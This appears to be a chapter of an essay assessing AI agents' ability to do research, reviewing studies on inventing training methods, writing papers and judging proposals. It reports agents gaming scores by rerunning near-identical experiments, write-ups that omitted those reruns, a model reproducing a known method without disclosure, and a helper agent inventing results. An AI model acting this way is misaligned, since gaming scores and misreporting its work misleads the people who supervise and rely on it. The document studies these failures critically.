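Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test for an "invention gap", using tasks that require new ideas. The foundation's definition of AGI compares AI with people, so the new test can show that AGI hasn't been achieved only if ordinary people can pass it. If the tasks require ideas that few people ever have, the test will set a higher standard than the foundation's own definition, and it will be fair to accuse the foundation of moving the goalposts.

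## Research work with no ready check on the answer

Much research has no quick check on the answer, unlike ARC-AGI-3, where a player learns at once when a level is complete, or mathematics, where Lean can check a proof. Suppose a researcher tries a new way of training a model and its test score rises by two points. The new method may have caused the rise, but so may lucky starting weights or a longer training run. Telling these apart takes causal reasoning and controlled experiments. Each experiment can take days, so the researcher has to plan which ones to run and how much of the budget to keep for later. The researcher also has to recognize when the method doesn't work and abandon it, but one failed experiment may not be enough evidence, because it may have been too small or had a bug.

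The evidence here comes from AI research, which several developers hope to automate.

### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment at Epoch AI in which agents had to match a training method that people had recently invented. The method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), comes from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model one score per attempt, so if a 200-line program fails because of one bad line, a method like GRPO makes all 200 lines less likely. But the error message often identifies the fault. Under SDPO, the model reads the message and recalculates the probability of each token in the failed program. Training then moves the model toward those revised probabilities, so that it avoids the bad line next time without needing the message.

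Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to each think of a new method that would beat a strong existing one, then build it, test it and write up the results. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access, and neither had seen the SDPO paper.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and excluded improvements that broke the task's rules. Fable 5's figure was 2%, which they treat as no improvement.

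The agents made several mistakes. Sol's small gain seems to have come from earlier methods it already had access to. Having new ideas is not strictly one of the three abilities, but self-correction includes finding a better approach after one fails, and neither agent did that.

When they got stuck, both agents reran nearly identical training runs, which gives chance more opportunities to produce a good score. If a useless method's scores vary around the baseline with a standard deviation of one point, the best of several runs will look like progress:

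| Runs | Average lead of the best run over the baseline |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 points |
| 5 | 1.2 points |
| 10 | 1.5 points |
| 20 | 1.9 points |

The transcripts show that both agents knew the reruns would inflate their scores, so their causal reasoning did not fail. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). Self-correction failed because the agents recognized that their methods were not working but kept using them. Planning also failed, because the reruns used computing time that could have gone to a different idea.

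The write-ups then made the errors harder for anyone else to correct. Fable 5's write-up included only a passing mention of its reruns, and Sol's omitted its own reruns entirely. Both covered their methods at length, as if the methods were new and effective. A supervisor would have to check everything, which would remove much of the benefit of delegating the work.

While Epoch was finishing the study, two newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any agent by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. Owen and Bye attribute its score mostly to memory. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to build SDPO but gave up after several bad results. This looks like a causal error, because SDPO was already known to work and the bad results more likely came from the agent's implementation or settings. It should have looked for the fault instead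 of dropping the idea. Fable 5 didn't match the original result either, even when given the text of the paper, so the agents had difficulty carrying out a good idea as well as coming up with one.

The experiment covers one invention and only two models whose training data did not describe it. It is also hard to repeat, because the training data of any later model may include the answer. Tracking progress this way requires a new, unpublished method each time.

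### Two questions from unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took questions from two unpublished papers so that the answers would not already be public. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for its own model calls and a separate budget for processors. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the agent's work as they would a submission to a top conference.

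One question was whether a model's personality traits, such as cheerfulness, correspond to separate directions in its weights that people could measure and combine. The other was how to raise an alarm when a certain kind of model for tables of data becomes less accurate in use, without knowing the right answers or reacting to harmless changes in the data.

The agents rented and debugged processors, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. They did all of the engineering, though a human had to fix one fault in the harness. Before the runs, nine of the eleven expert collaborators who gave a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve, which was too pessimistic.

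The reviewers still rejected both papers without hesitation. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper got a 2 and the alarm paper a 1. Their main reasons were about the research itself:

- **Choice of material.** The personality agent studied five traits it had apparently picked by hand, using small sets of examples it had written or generated itself. When it added five more traits, the results did not hold up.
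- **A measure that may be circular.** It trained a model on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait largely by counting typical words. The count would go up even if the training had changed nothing except vocabulary.
- **A conclusion that did not follow.** The alarm agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none of them helped, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap".
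- **Little that was new.** The alarm the second agent did recommend was, in Nguyen's view, very close to published work.

Both reviewers also found the writing dense and hard to follow.

The circular measure is a failure of causal reasoning because the agent did not separate the trait from another effect of the same training. Proving that no signal could work is as hard as proving that no plan can reach a goal, because the argument has to cover every signal, including those nobody has tried.

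The agents also failed at planning. The personality agent set aside 42 hours for exploration and planned to compare three methods, but it settled on a method after five hours, having tried only one. The alarm agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. Both agents spent less than half of their money for model calls.

Quick rejection would be fine if the experiments had been good enough to justify it. Suppose an idea has a 30% chance of being good, and a test wrongly favors a bad idea 5% of the time. How much a failed test should count against the idea depends on how often the test would have picked up a good one:

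| Share of good ideas the test detects | Chance the idea is good after it fails the test |
|---|---|
| 30% | 24% |
| 60% | 15% |
| 90% | 4% |

Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents tested their ideas on small datasets with weak methods and treated the failures as final. But an idea that fails a weak test is nearly as promising as it was before. Since the agents began with their most ambitious ideas, they discarded the best ones first.

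### Plenty of criticism, little correction

Each of the two agents could send its draft to a second copy of the model, which saw only the finished paper and a review form. In fifteen rounds of revision, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started again, although the harness allowed it.

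The agents were much better at correcting local errors. When a repeat of the alarm experiment seemed to reverse the main finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. In five cases a helper agent invented or misreported results, and the main agent caught all five. The agents could check these errors against something definite, but they had no such check for a badly chosen research question. The AI reviews mixed the fatal objections in with many small ones, so the agents gave both similar weight.

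It is also unclear how good the AI reviewer was, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. An outside reviewing tool recommended accepting some early drafts, and the agents relied on that verdict more than on the harsher ones.

Epoch's agents tried to get high scores by luck, but Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind. Their agents dropped exciting claims when the evidence contradicted them and reported negative results. The two studies used different models, so the contrast is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that agents are most likely to cheat when their task is to raise a score.

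Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the submissions and had their own views on how to answer the questions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The instructions to the agent required a paper, even if it had nothing to report. The original authors had spent months on their work, and nobody asked a person to try either question in six days.

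A rerun of the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness makes it less likely that the first harness was to blame. Sol had the opposite budgeting problem. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had too little left to test its chosen solution properly. It used a real dataset, whereas Opus had relied mostly on artificial changes, but it too produced a negative result and nothing new. Kirgis and colleagues did not test Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. If the same limits applied in Epoch's experiment, they may help explain Fable's 2%.

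### Agents that beat experienced researchers

Agents have done far better on some other research problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents look for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Public benchmarks already measured each behavior. The agents proposed methods and training data, tried them, and used the scores to decide what to try next, while keeping the models' general abilities largely intact.

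The agents found improvements for all ten. According to Anthropic, their best methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the starting score and a perfect one, while the researchers closed 20%.

That comparison somewhat favors the agents, because it sets their best ideas, found by repeated testing, against the researchers' average idea. But agents do have the advantage of testing many ideas cheaply, and their success on unseen benchmarks makes it unlikely that they had only tuned their ideas to the scores they saw during testing.

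An earlier project had a similar result. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to work out how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. Nine agents worked in parallel for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 97% of the gap between the weaker model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers.

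### Does a score explain the difference?

A quick, trustworthy score makes causal reasoning, planning and self-correction easier. An agent can learn what a change does by making it and looking at the result. It doesn't need to plan far ahead, because it can use each result to choose the next experiment. It can also spot a failing idea before building a whole paper on it. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had no such score for whether their papers answered the question.

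But Epoch's agents also had a score and did badly. They may have had less room to improve. Epoch's baseline was already strong, so gains were hard to find and easy to confuse with luck, while the small models in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's study apparently had plenty of bad behavior left to remove. Epoch also asked for a new idea, whereas a familiar method can still reduce deception in a model nobody has tried it on.

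Results from the AI company Prime Intellect support this reading. Its agents worked without internet access on a training problem with a clear score. The models differed greatly in how well they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results. Some made good progress, but none invented a fundamentally new method. A clear score seems to help agents improve existing methods much more than it helps them invent new ones.

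These studies used different models, budgets and questions, so comparing them does not settle the matter. That would require giving the same agents the same question with and without a score, which none of the studies did.

### Choosing between ideas

Without a score, a researcher has to judge which ideas deserve the effort. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this judgment in models by asking them which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers rated them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The test consists of 92 pairs for which one researcher was confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart.

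Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' choices on 60% of the pairs, the highest of the 19 models tested. Other researchers' ratings agreed with those choices an estimated 77% of the time, though this figure applies to pairs chosen because the difference seemed clear. People also found the task hard. Before discussing the proposals, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

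Fable's 60% may be partly luck, for the same reason that reruns helped Epoch's agents. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%. If 19 models guessed independently, the best would average about 60%. There is some evidence that Fable was doing more than guessing. Baig and colleagues found that its score rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned for longer, and rose by the same amount when it had to rate proposals one at a time.

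Doing well at other work did not seem to help much. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general agent tests, yet both scored near chance. The margin of error is about ten points either way, so the scores don't reliably show which model has better judgment.

Some of the errors have identifiable causes that look fixable. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the question that had prompted them, despite instructions not to.

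A larger problem is that nobody carried out the proposals, so the test measures agreement with ten researchers, who may be wrong about which projects would have succeeded.

### What poor judgment does to a plan

The search method A*, described in the section on planning, relies partly on a heuristic, an estimate of the steps remaining, to decide what to explore next. Researchers similarly use their judgment to decide which ideas to pursue. If an agent has eight ideas, it could pick one by comparing them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. If it chooses the better idea in each pair 77% of the time, the best idea wins all three rounds with probability 0.77³, or 46%. The chance falls to 22% if the agent is right 60% of the time, and to 12.5% if it guesses. If each idea takes a month to test, a poor choice at the start can waste more time than any mistake in the experiments.

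An agent needs the same judgment to decide when to give up on an idea. After a failed experiment, it has to compare that idea with the ones it could try instead. If it gets such comparisons right 60% of the time, it will leave the better idea or stay with the worse one the other 40%. More criticism won't help much if the agent can't tell which objections are fatal. This may be why the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study could fix a statistical error within hours but never replaced a bad approach.

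Mistakes are most dangerous where they would go unnoticed. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that handing safety research to agents could convince people that a dangerously misaligned system is safe, even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone.

All of these results may soon be out of date. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 were no longer the best models by the end of the year, and Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons on checkable tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scored models on Epoch's own work, which includes planning research projects. The highest-scoring models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65% of the requirements on average.

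In support of their own result, Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that frontier models earlier in 2026 did not get better at a complex board game even after 30 attempts with notes. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that newer models, Fable 5.2 and two versions of Gemini 4, improved substantially over ten attempts. But a board game has a score, so this is weaker evidence that they would now abandon a bad research idea.
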